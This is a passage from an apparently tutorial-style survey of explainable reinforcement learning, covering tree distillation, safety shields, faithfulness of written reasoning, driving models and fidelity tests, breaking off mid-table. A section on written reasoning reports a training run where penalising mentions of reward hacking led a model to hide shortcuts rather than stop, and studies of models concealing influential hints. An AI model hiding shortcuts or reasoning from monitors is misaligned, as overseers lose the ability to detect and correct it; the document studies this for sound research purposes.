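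The engineer can leave the network in control and use the tree as a surrogate, which only describes the network. Any disagreement between the two is then an error in the description. Alternatively, the tree can replace the network and drive the car. Its rules then determine the car's actions, and a disagreement with the old network matters only if it changes how well the car drives.

Suppose the log contains 10,000 steps. In 100 of them, including step 40, a pedestrian is at the kerb, the vehicle ahead drives on, and the network continues too. The tree's only rule for pedestrians is to brake if one is less than 15 metres away. If the tree matches the network on the other 9,900 steps, the two agree 99 per cent of the time but disagree on all 100 steps that resemble the failure. An engineer who trusted the tree would conclude that the car brakes for pedestrians. The same tree would be a good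 replacement for the network at this crossing, because braking earns more reward there.

This kind of error is likely because programs that fit trees add the questions that remove the most errors overall, so a situation that makes up 1 per cent of the data may never get a question of its own.

### VIPER

VIPER tries to make the tree most accurate where mistakes cost most. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, use the trained network as a teacher:

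1. Run the network and record the states it visits and the actions it chooses.
2. Give each state a weight equal to the return that the worst action would lose: $w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$.
3. Draw a training set from the recorded states, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and fit a tree to it.
4. Let the tree act, record the states it visits, label each with the action the network would have chosen, and add them to the data.
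5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the tree that performs best in a separate evaluation.

The fourth step comes from an older method, DAGGER. A tree trained only on the network's journeys has no data on the situations that the tree's own mistakes lead to, such as drifting towards the kerb. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) found that policies trained without this step earned less reward.

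VIPER adds the weights to address a problem that Bastani and colleagues illustrate with a corridor, for example one with 99 squares on each side of the start. The best policy walks left and takes a side exit just before the last square, earning 300. A policy that always walks left makes the same choice on 99 of its 100 steps but misses the exit and earns nothing. A policy that always walks right disagrees with the best one almost everywhere, yet earns just under 300 at the other end. Counting disagreements therefore favours the policy that always walks left, even though it loses far more return.

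For a greedy policy, this weight equals the HIGHLIGHTS importance score, so it is also low where the network underestimates a danger. At step 40 the weight is 0.4. Beside an oncoming lorry, where swerving would lower the return by 100, the weight is 100, so VIPER is 250 times as likely to draw that state for training. An engineer who wants the tree to describe the failure should measure the tree's agreement with the network separately on scenes like step 40 and, if agreement is low, raise those scenes' weights by hand.

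### What a solver can prove about a tree

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward | What the researchers verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21.0 | 21.0 | How far five sample states can change before the action does |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | After a repair, the paddle never misses |
| CartPole | 3 | 200 | 200 | The pole stays up for the first ten steps |
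| Half-cheetah (a running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | Nothing |

The trees earned the maximum reward in the first three tasks. To score perfectly in Atari Pong, DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes, about ten times as many as VIPER.

A tree consists of comparisons between numbers, so a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, can check all possible states at once. Bastani and colleagues did this for a simplified Pong in which a paddle plays against a wall. They used the solver to look for any starting position in the upper half of the screen from which the ball would get past the paddle. It found one near the edge, where the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. After they added a rule to the tree for this case, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

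The original network didn't fail in this situation, so copying it into a tree introduced the fault. If the tree had been a surrogate for the network, the solver would have reported a fault that the network didn't have. The proof about the tree also doesn't apply to the network, which may have its own faults.

Proofs of this kind also depend on a model of the environment, and the CartPole proof uses simplified physics. For Atari Pong the researchers had no such model, so they could check only how sensitive the tree's actions were to small changes in the state. The check took less than three seconds per state. A tool for verifying neural networks took 12 to 649 seconds on four of the same states and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour.

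### Programs and logic rules

A readable policy can also be a short program. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) train a network, then search for a program, written in a small language designed for the task, that behaves like the network. In a car-racing simulator, the programs could drive more smoothly than the networks and transferred more easily to situations not seen in training. Bastani and colleagues object that networks outperform such programs even on CartPole.

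Inductive logic programming searches for if-then rules that account for a set of examples. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the logged actions of two simulated warehouse robots that deliver requested shelves. One resulting rule is that a robot moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one square to the north.

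To measure how well the rules fit, the researchers calculated the activation rate, which is the share of the robots' actions that the rules implied. It rose during training from around 8 per cent to almost 30 per cent. Although the rules looked sensible, they still left more than two thirds of the robots' actions unexplained at the end of training. The rules for loading a shelf were the most reliable. The activation rate can also overstate how well a rule fits if the rule is too broad. The rule "always brake" would score 100 per cent for braking, because the measure ignores the steps on which the car continued.

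*SYMBXRL* (Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues, 2025) uses logical terms to describe agents that manage mobile networks. A term can record, for example, that the number of users has risen to a high level. The program can also replace an agent's action with one that led to a higher reward in a similar past situation, which raised the median total reward by 12 per cent. This is evidence that the descriptions are useful for control, but it doesn't show that they explain why the agent chose its actions.

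### Training the tree directly

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduces SYMPOL, which avoids copying errors by training a tree with PPO from the start. A yes-or-no question has no useful gradient, because a slight change to the 15-metre threshold usually changes no answers. When choosing an action, SYMPOL rounds each answer to yes or no, but it calculates the gradient as if the rounding hadn't happened. The critic can remain a neural network because it isn't used to choose actions after training.

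The table compares these trees with a network and with trees copied from a network by a simplified form of VIPER. Higher rewards are better.

| Task | Network | Tree trained directly | Copied tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 476 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | −72 | −80 | −75 |
| MountainCar (driving up a steep hill) | 95 | 94 | 96 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −323 | −854 |
| LunarLander | 241 | −57 | −150 |

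Direct training helped most in the last two tasks, and the directly trained trees averaged about 50 nodes, compared with 292 for the copied ones. But neither kind of tree came close to the network's score in LunarLander, where 200 counts as solving the task.

The trees can also reveal that an agent has learned the wrong goal. In one grid world, an agent had to avoid lava and reach a goal that was always in the top right corner. Its tree contained rules for following the wall and avoiding lava, but none for finding the goal. Marton and colleagues concluded that the agent would fail if the goal or the lava moved, and a test confirmed this. After they retrained it with varied positions, the agent solved the new levels. Networks trained on the original level failed in the same way, but finding that out required a test with moved objects.

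### Pong agents that followed the opponent

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found a similar shortcut in Pong. Their agents, called SCoBots, receive a list of objects instead of an image. Human-readable functions calculate relations between the objects, such as distances and speeds. A small network learns to choose actions from these quantities, and VIPER then converts the network into a decision tree.

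In Pong, the tree chose its moves by comparing the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball. In 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 99.6 per cent.

To check this reading of the tree, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The scores of both the SCoBots and ordinary deep agents trained on images fell to the level of random play. Saliency maps for the deep agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked like a sensible strategy. An invisible opponent also makes the image unfamiliar, which could explain part of the deep agents' drop, so the researchers also tested a version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. They conclude that the results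 cast doubt on the maps.

They corrected the shortcut by removing the opponent from the list of objects and training again. The new agents could play with or without a visible opponent. Their average score in the normal game was 17.5, compared with 17.2 before, so the score alone would not have shown the fault or the repair.

The same correction wouldn't work for the car at the crossing, which needs to see the vehicle ahead to avoid hitting it. Its training would have to include more scenes in which that vehicle drives past a waiting pedestrian.

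### Explaining a safety shield

A shield is a separate program that blocks unsafe actions while the policy is running. It requires a model of the environment and a safety rule, such as "never collide". For each state and action, it calculates the risk of breaking the rule within h steps:

$$\text{risk}(s,a,h) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \text{risk}(s',h-1)$$

The risk of the next state, s′, is calculated on the assumption that the agent takes the safest available actions from then on. The shield blocks every action whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold. If every action's risk exceeds it, the shield allows only the least risky action.

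The result is usually a table too large to read. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain it with three smaller trees. In their example, a car is 4 metres from an obstacle, and its driver asks why it may not keep its speed. Because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres, the first tree classifies the state as critical, meaning that only some actions are safe. The second shows that only braking is allowed below 5 metres. The third shows that if the car kept its speed, it would be 2 metres from the obstacle at the next step, and even braking would then lead to a collision.

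For a three-lane motorway, the shield had 232,216 entries. The first tree had 57 nodes, and trees of the second kind averaged about 45. The first tree classifies every state exactly as the shield does, so it can't be wrong about a rare case in the way a surrogate can. However, the trees explain why the shield blocked an action, not why the policy chose it, and they are only as accurate as the model of the environment. Rieder and colleagues haven't yet tested them with users.

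A shield might not have intervened at step 40. Continuing led to a collision in 5 per cent of runs because the policy tended to keep going afterwards, whereas a shield assumes the safest later actions. If braking at step 41 would still prevent a collision, the shield would let the car continue at step 40 and block it later.

### Should high-stakes policies be readable from the start?

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should use readable models instead of explaining unreadable ones. An explanation that matched a model perfectly would make the model unnecessary, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, nobody knows whether a particular case is in the other 10 per cent. A separate explanation also gives developers two models to debug instead of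 one.

Rudin also disputes that readable models must be less accurate. A three-rule model based on age and past crimes predicted re-arrest as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US courts that requires more than 130 inputs. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin proposes that nobody should use an unreadable model for a decision that deeply affects lives without first proving that no readable model is similarly accurate.

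Rudin's examples are single predictions from a table of meaningful data, whereas in reinforcement learning a small error can lead to states where the policy makes further errors. The evidence on whether readable policies can perform as well as networks is mixed. Trees matched networks in CartPole and Pong but did much worse in LunarLander. Kohler and colleagues made the broadest comparison, copying networks into about 40,000 trees, linear formulas and very small networks. The copies almost always matched the original networks on simple control tasks, but on average they did worse on simulated robots and Atari games.

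One study compared the readability of policies by rewriting each one as plain Python without loops or library functions. It measured how long each program took to choose an action, as a stand-in for the effort of following one decision, and the program's size in bytes, as a stand-in for the effort of reading all of it. Trees chose actions quickly because each decision uses only one path, but small networks sometimes had smaller programs. No type of policy was best on every task. A tree offered the best balance of reward and readability in Pong, and a small network did in LunarLander. These measures don't show whether people understand the policies, since a short list of multiplications can be quick to read without making the reason for an action clear.

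Trees can also be too large to follow. The 769-node Pong tree contains 384 questions, while Rudin cites an estimate that people can keep about seven items in mind at once. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the rules behind a VIPER tree's action can always be listed, but a person can't work through a deep tree unaided. Some of this size is avoidable, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. Including relations between objects in the inputs also helps. An ordinary tree tests one number at a time, so it needs many questions to establish whether one object is to the left of another, but only one if the difference between their positions is an input. Without such relations, the SCoBot trees did worse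 in six of nine games.

The state may be too complex for readable rules. In the submarine game Seaquest, which Kohler and colleagues described with 180 numbers, none of their readable policies reached the target score. Raw images are harder still, because a question about one pixel means little to a reader. The Pong trees avoided this problem by using the positions of objects, which SCoBots got almost without error from the game's memory. When Delfosse and colleagues simulated a detector that missed 5 per cent of objects and slightly misplaced the rest, agents learned about as well as without these errors in every game except one. But those agents used networks to choose their actions, so the test doesn't show how well trees would perform with such errors.

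Rudin's proposal is therefore practical for policies that receive a few meaningful measurements, since a developer can train both a tree and a network and compare their returns. In a car with a camera, only the part that chooses actions could be a tree, and a neural network would probably still have to detect pedestrians. If that network missed someone at the kerb, the tree would correctly apply its rule for an empty crossing, and reading the tree would not reveal the error.

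## Using the policy's own written reasons

A decision tree fitted to a network explains the policy from the outside, but some newer policies write their own explanations. Language models trained by reinforcement learning usually write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and some driving models write a sentence about the road before they choose a path. If the car at the crossing did this, the engineer could read why it drove on, provided the explanation was true.

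Engineers also give a language model the logs of an agent that can't write, and ask the model to explain what the agent did. The model has no access to the agent's computation beyond what the logs contain. A policy's own reasons may be closer to the real cause because they come from the network that also chooses the action, but this isn't guaranteed.

### Describing another agent from its logs

In *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) asked seven language models to explain the actions of two PPO agents, one that balances a pole (CartPole) and one that lands a spacecraft (Lunar Lander). They used 15 states per task. Each prompt described the task and the agent's goal, then listed the state, the chosen action and an attribution for each input, calculated with integrated gradients. Experts scored every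 explanation from 0 to 2 on soundness (whether it was correct about the task and the agent's goal) and on fidelity (whether it mentioned the inputs with the largest attributions).

| Error in the landing task | Score |
|---|---|
| Wrong effect: the left engine fires to correct a tilt to the right | Soundness 0 |
| Contradicts the goal: the agent pushes left to get away from the landing pad | Soundness 0 |
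| Vague: the left engine helps to stabilise the craft | Soundness 1 |
| Incomplete: mentions the tilt but not the rotation, when both mattered | Fidelity 1 |
| Irrelevant: mentions vertical speed, which had no influence | Fidelity 0 |

An unsound explanation also scored 0 for fidelity. The researchers compared a single prompt with two more expensive methods. In the first, a tree search, the language model criticised and rewrote its explanation several times, and an evaluator scored the versions. The second was fine-tuning on 500 checked examples per task. These are the average soundness scores for the landing task:

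| Language model | Single prompt | Tree search | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 | not tested |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.93 | 2.00 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.51 | 1.90 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 0.72 | 1.22 | 1.81 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.90 |

The two reasoning models made few or no errors even with a single prompt, so the test is probably too easy to distinguish current models. Even a perfect score isn't enough for an engineer, because the prompt already contained the attributions. A language model could score perfectly on fidelity by putting them into sentences, and if the attributions were misleading, the explanation would be too.

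The soundness score is a bigger problem when the agent is faulty, because it penalises any explanation that contradicts the intended goal. The CoinRun agents described earlier ran to the right instead of seeking the coin. A language model that correctly reported this would score 0, while one that invented a connection to the coin could score 2.

Belouadah and colleagues also had three language models score the landing explanations by majority vote. The vote matched the experts' score in 76 per cent of cases for soundness and 72 per cent for fidelity. But the experts had given 70 to 75 per cent of the explanations a 2, so always giving a 2 would have matched them about as often. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.63 for soundness and 0.61 for fidelity. It reached 0.77 after the researchers augmented the data to reduce the imbalance.

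The task is harder without attributions. Belouadah and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues (2025), who found that language models struggled to infer an agent's policy from its recorded interactions alone.

### How a policy writes its own reasons

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given everything that came before, and the program picks one. If x is the input, y the written reasoning and a the answer or action, the probability of the whole output is

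$$p(y, a \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\; p(a \mid x, y)$$

The last factor depends on both x and y, so the model can base its action on the reasoning, on the input directly, or on both. Reinforcement learning often rewards only the result, such as a correct answer. It then makes the reasoning that preceded a good result more likely, whether or not that reasoning contributed to the result.

A policy's written reasons can play three roles. They can be part of the computation, as when a model writes down the intermediate products of a long multiplication and needs them to compute the final sum. They can be a summary, if the network had already selected an action and the text gives the real reasons for it. Or they can be added afterwards, giving plausible reasons that had no influence on the action. The same sentence could play any of these roles, so reading it isn't enough to tell which.

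Much of a network's computation never appears as text, because it happens before each token is written. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) reposts a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", a technique for reasoning outside the usual written sequence. In general, a network with recurrent depth runs some of its layers repeatedly before it produces the next token, much as the Sokoban agent ran its layers three times before each move. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that, according to safety researchers, Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text, which would leave engineers less to learn from reading that text.

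### Changing a cue

One way to test written reasons is to add a cue that changes the answer and see whether the text mentions it. For example, a researcher asks a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a note that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the note probably caused the switch, and faithful reasons should mention the note.

If 200 out of 1,000 answers switch to C when the note is added, and the reasoning mentions the note in 50 of those, the acknowledgement rate is 25 per cent. Some of those answers would have changed anyway, because the program picks tokens at random. If asking the original question again moves 40 answers to C, only about 160 switches were due to the note, and the rate is closer to 31 per cent.

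*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, often failed to mention hints that had influenced their answers. For some types of hint, they mentioned them only 25 per cent of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training. However, the experiment used only one set of exam questions and one type of hint, which exploits a model's tendency to agree with the user. A model has no single faithfulness rate, because the result also depends on the task and the type of hint.

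How often a model appears to acknowledge a hint also depends on which text the researcher reads. Many reasoning models write a long working text before a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites a comparison of 12 open-weight models that acknowledged hints at different rates in the two texts, and tests the hypothesis that models mention hints mainly in the working text. An engineer who logs only the final answer may therefore miss a reason that the model wrote down.

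That comparison searched for keywords, which can overstate faithfulness. The search would count "The professor suggests C, but I will work it out myself" as faithful because it contains a keyword, even if the note caused the answer and the sentence is therefore false.

### Editing or deleting the reasoning

The cue test shows whether the text leaves out a known influence. Researchers test whether the text influences the action by changing it and letting the model continue from there. *Lie to Me* lists several versions of this test, including cutting the reasoning short, paraphrasing it, and inserting a mistake. If the answer stays the same after most of the reasoning is removed, the model didn't need the missing part. If a paraphrase changes the answer, the answer depended on something other than the text's meaning. Another method trains the model to unlearn the content of one reasoning step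 and checks whether its answer changes.

Probes can also help. One group found that it could read some models' final answers from their activations early on, while the models kept writing reasoning as if the question were still open.

The two tests measure different things, so an engineer needs both. Suppose a version of the crossing car writes "The road is clear, so keep going" at step 40 and gives braking a probability of 0.1. When the engineer deletes the lead vehicle from the scene, that probability rises to 0.9. The vehicle influenced the action, but the sentence doesn't mention it. The engineer then restores the vehicle and replaces the sentence with "A pedestrian is stepping off the kerb, so give way". The text has a strong effect on the action if the probability of braking rises to 0.8, and almost none if it stays near 0.1.

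| | Editing the text changes the action | Editing the text changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **The text mentions the lead vehicle** | It is part of the computation | It may be a correct summary |
| **The text omits the lead vehicle** | It is part of the computation but leaves out a cause | It is probably a story added afterwards |

An inserted sentence may be unlike anything the model would write in that scene, and the model may react to its strangeness rather than its meaning. The engineer should also try a paraphrase of the original sentence and an irrelevant sentence of similar length. If the model is responding to meaning, neither should have much effect.

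### What happens when training penalises the text

Training a model to write better reasons carries a risk, as an accident at Google shows. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning the reward in a way the designers didn't intend, for instance with code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

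Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of related terms, fell by 61 per cent during training. Yet features typical of shortcuts became 26 per cent more common in the solutions, and the share of shortcuts taken without any mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

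If the number of shortcuts grew in line with those features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who tracked only the vocabulary would have seen a large improvement while the model's behaviour was getting worse.

Penalising a policy for mentioning a shortcut in its reasoning can teach it to hide the shortcut rather than stop using it. Suppose an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average, a shortcut earns 1.0, and mentioning the shortcut incurs a penalty of 0.5. The shortcut then earns 0.5 if the reasoning mentions it and 1.0 if it doesn't. Training favours whichever output earns most, which here is the unmentioned shortcut.

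The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models. But Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden, and the mentions stayed roughly constant. This supports the conclusion that the penalty on the text caused the decline. Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

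Rewarding explanations for looking good creates the same problem as penalizing them for looking bad. The grader sees the text but not the computation behind it, so a convincing false reason gets as much reward as a true one. After such training, a sensible explanation is weaker evidence that the policy acted for sensible reasons.

### Driving models that write before they steer

Nvidia trains its Alpamayo models with rewards for their written reasons. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the model receives camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short "chain of causation", and then produces a path for the next six seconds. For example, it might write that the car is slowing down because a pedestrian is entering the crossing.

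The model first learns to write these chains from 700,000 labelled video segments. Human annotators watch two seconds of driving and list what could influence the driver. They then watch the next six seconds, identify the driver's decision, and write a sentence connecting it to items on their list. Language models such as GPT-5 label most of the data in a similar way. The two-stage procedure stops labellers from citing events that hadn't happened yet. But the labels are observers' guesses about why a human driver acted, so the model learns to write plausible reasons for driving, not to report its own computation.

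Reinforcement learning then adds several rewards. For the quality of the reasoning, another model compares the text with the reference label and grades it from 0 to 5. For consistency, a program translates the planned path into basic manoeuvres, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and extracts the intended manoeuvre from the text. The reward is 1 if the two match in both speed and steering, and 0 if they don't or if the program can't interpret the text. A third reward covers the safety of the path. Nvidia's researchers tested the combinations on a model with 0.5 billion parameters:

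| Training | Average distance from the human driver's path | Reasoning grade | Consistency | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Plus reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Plus reasoning and consistency rewards | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Plus all three rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding the reasoning alone made the text look much better but match the driving less often. The consistency reward corrected this, and the planned paths also came closer to those of human drivers.

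The consistency score of 0.85 measures only whether the manoeuvre in the text matches the car's, so it doesn't show whether the text gives the real cause. If the car brakes for a red light and the text attributes the braking to a pedestrian, the consistency reward is still 1. The reasoning grade covers causes, but it compares the stated cause with the label rather than with what influenced the network.

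Agreement between the written reasons and the path also doesn't prove that the reasons control the path. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) states that the part of Alpamayo that produces the path receives the images, the car's past motion and the prompt as well as the written reasons. The reasons and the path could match simply because both depend on the same images.

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested this on a later version, Alpamayo 1.5, by inserting reasons that contradicted the scene's original ones. The paths hardly changed. In that model, the text appears to be closer to a forecast of the manoeuvre than a cause of it, so editing the sentence at the crossing would probably not make the car brake.

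In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, Alpamayo-R1 left the road in 11 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent for a version trained without written reasons. But this may be because learning to name the causes in a scene improves how the network processes images, even if the path hardly depends on the text once the car is driving. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) makes a similar objection to earlier work that compared models trained with and without written reasoning. It proposes testing one fixed model instead, by editing its reasons and, in a separate test, removing an important object from the camera image to see whether both the text and the path change.

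Chembu and colleagues also tested whether driving models can tell causes from irrelevant objects. For each scene, they separated objects that affect the car now (a green light), objects that soon could (a pedestrian waiting at the kerb) and objects that don't matter (a parked van). They asked 13 models 7,285 questions, such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. Guessing would score about 46 per cent, since five sixths of the questions had two possible answers. The best model answered 70.6 per cent correctly, and four did worse than chance.

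Training for driving seems to have weakened this ability. Driving models scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower than general-purpose models built on the same language model. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 33.7 points lower. Chembu and colleagues suspect that the consistency reward contributed to this drop, but they would have to retrain the model without that reward to confirm it.

Models that answered more questions correctly weren't better at adjusting their paths when the scene changed. Most either overreacted or kept to the original path. With only 13 models, a correlation below about 0.55 wouldn't have been statistically significant, so a moderate link could have gone unnoticed. Even so, a correct answer about a pedestrian isn't enough to predict that a driving model will brake for one.

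## Testing the explanation and repairing the policy

According to the engineer's explanation, the car failed at the crossing because the network underestimates the risk of driving on when the vehicle ahead drives on. The engineer should test this explanation before retraining the network, because a repair based on a wrong explanation may leave the fault in place. If other people will rely on the explanation, the engineer also needs to know whether it helps them.

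### Removal and insertion tests

A fidelity test changes what an explanation marks as important and measures the effect on the policy. The survey by Cheng and colleagues describes two versions. One removes the inputs, steps or training records marked as important, which should change the agent's performance a lot. The other removes the rest, which should change it little.

For an image, the deletion test removes pixels in the order of their supposed importance. The insertion test starts with a fully covered image and restores pixels in the same order. If f is the network's output for the original action, the two scores are areas under curves:

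$$\text{Deletion} = \int_0^1 f(x_{-\theta})\,d\theta, \qquad \text{Insertion} = \int_0^1 f(x_{+\theta})\,d\theta$$

Here x₋θ is the image without its most important fraction θ, and x₊θ is the covered image with only that fraction restored. A good explanation has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. In the crossing example, let f be Q(continue) minus Q(brake), which is 0.4 for the full image. Removing the lead vehicle first lowers f to −1.0, while removing the pedestrian first raises it to 1.0. An explanation that ranks the lead vehicle first therefore gets a lower, and so better, deletion score.

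A score means little until the engineer compares it with the score of a random explanation. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* made this comparison on 1,000 states from each of four games. The researchers covered each image with either black or random colours, then restored about 1.2 per cent of it at a time. SARFA had created its maps by covering patches with black. The table shows its insertion scores for the advantage of the chosen action.

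| Game | SARFA, black cover | Random map, black cover | SARFA, random colours | Random map, random colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 1.70 | 0.06 | −0.74 | −0.22 |
| Breakout | 0.53 | 0.07 | −0.92 | −0.76 |
| Frostbite | 1.22 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Space Invaders | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

SARFA clearly beat the random maps when the test covered pixels with black but scored below them when it used random colours, though the scores varied widely between states. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, the random maps beat every method in the random-colour test. When the researchers created SARFA's maps with noise instead of black, its random-colour score in Pac-Man rose to 1.12, but its results with black fell to about the level of the random maps. The scores therefore partly measure whether the map and the test cover pixels in the same way.

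Extracted rules need other measures. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) counts the states that no rule covers, and measures how accurately the rules predict the agent's actions and how much reward the agent gets when the rules control it. Rules that get a high reward could replace the policy, but only the accuracy shows how well they describe it.

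### How removal can mislead

Suppose the engineer covers the lead vehicle with a black rectangle and the margin rises by 1.9. Rectangles of the same size over shopfronts raise it by 0.5 on average, although shopfronts should not matter. The network never saw black rectangles in training, so part of its reaction is to the rectangle itself. When the engineer instead deletes the vehicle in the simulator and renders the scene again, the margin rises by only 1.4.

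The same problem affects tests of critical steps. Several random actions in a row may leave the car sideways on the pavement, where the policy has no experience. A large loss of reward then shows that the policy recovers badly from strange positions, but the original decision may not have mattered.

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) summarises several remedies. One, ROAR, retrains the model on the altered inputs so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. For a policy, this means testing a new network that may not have the fault. *F-Fidelity* (2024) makes a smaller change by fine-tuning the model on inputs with random parts missing, then limits how much the test may remove. An engineer with a simulator can usually avoid both methods by rendering a realistic scene without the object, much as Atrey and colleagues did with Atari games.

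Fidelity scores can be wrong for other reasons too. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) tested four types of metric on explanations of known fidelity, and all four gave scores far worse than the true values. It is safer to predict a specific result, such as "the car will brake if the lead vehicle is gone", and check it directly.

### Randomised networks and different seeds

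An explanation of what a network has learned should change if someone replaces the network's weights with random numbers. The randomised-network check replaces them one layer at a time, starting with the output layer. In the Atari benchmark, randomising the output layer changed the blur-based maps of Greydanus and colleagues only a little, although that layer affects the action most directly. The formula for these maps counts changes in the scores of all actions. Counting only changes in the chosen action's score made the maps depend much more on the learned weights.

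*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) applied a similar check to policies that choose a delivery vehicle's next stop. In one type of network, altering the stop with the highest attribution changed the decision in 47 per cent of steps after training, but also in 27 per cent with random weights. For a graph-based network, the figures were 49 and 12 per cent. Running the deletion test only on the trained networks would have made their explanations look about equally good, although design rather than training accounted for much more of the first network's result than of the second's.

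Passing the check isn't strong evidence for an explanation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes passing as a necessary condition that may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

The delivery study also compared four copies of each policy, trained with different random seeds. Two copies had the same most important stop only about half the time, but the same most important type of constraint in 63 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the design. An engineer could therefore trust a general statement about constraints more than one about a particular stop. Even for a single network, three attribution methods did almost equally well in the deletion test but gave different results for which type of constraint mattered most.

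### Testing whether an explanation helps people

Researchers often ask people whether an explanation was satisfying or helped them understand the agent. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such ratings measure opinions and can depend on the wording of the questions and on who answers them. In the CausalXRL study, for example, eight players rated the causal graphs as highly consistent with the agents' strategies, but their ratings couldn't establish whether the graphs were consistent.

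Gyevnar and Towers recommend tasks with answers that researchers can check. Researchers can ask people to predict the agent's next action, then compare the predictions with what the policy does. This test is simple to run, but some actions are easy to guess, and a single action reveals little about an episode of several hundred actions. Researchers who have trained several agents with different rewards can also ask people to identify an agent's goal.

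Choosing between two agents is closer to the decision a developer makes before deployment. If one agent has a planted fault, the researchers know which choice is right. Olson and colleagues used this design for the Space Invaders agent that couldn't see its own ship. Every participant judged both agents before and after seeing explanations, so the researchers could measure the improvement.

A planted fault can also test fidelity. Huber and colleagues generated counterfactuals for the same flawed agent, targeting actions opposite to the ones it originally chose. Neither their method nor the earlier one moved the ship in this agent's counterfactuals, but both sometimes moved it in the normal agent's.

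Gyevnar and Towers also recommend including a group that sees no explanation, since people may do well by guessing or watching the agent. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) randomly assigned 70 people to see explanations or not. The plan was to measure how accurately they found the causes of failures separately from their satisfaction and trust.

### Confidence without accuracy

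Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) directly compared four kinds of explanation in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with a different goal: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as quickly as possible. They then showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which goal each agent had. Each person answered four questions per kind of explanation, and guessing would score 25 per cent.

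| Explanation | Correct goals | Correct when confident or very confident | Average rating for understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
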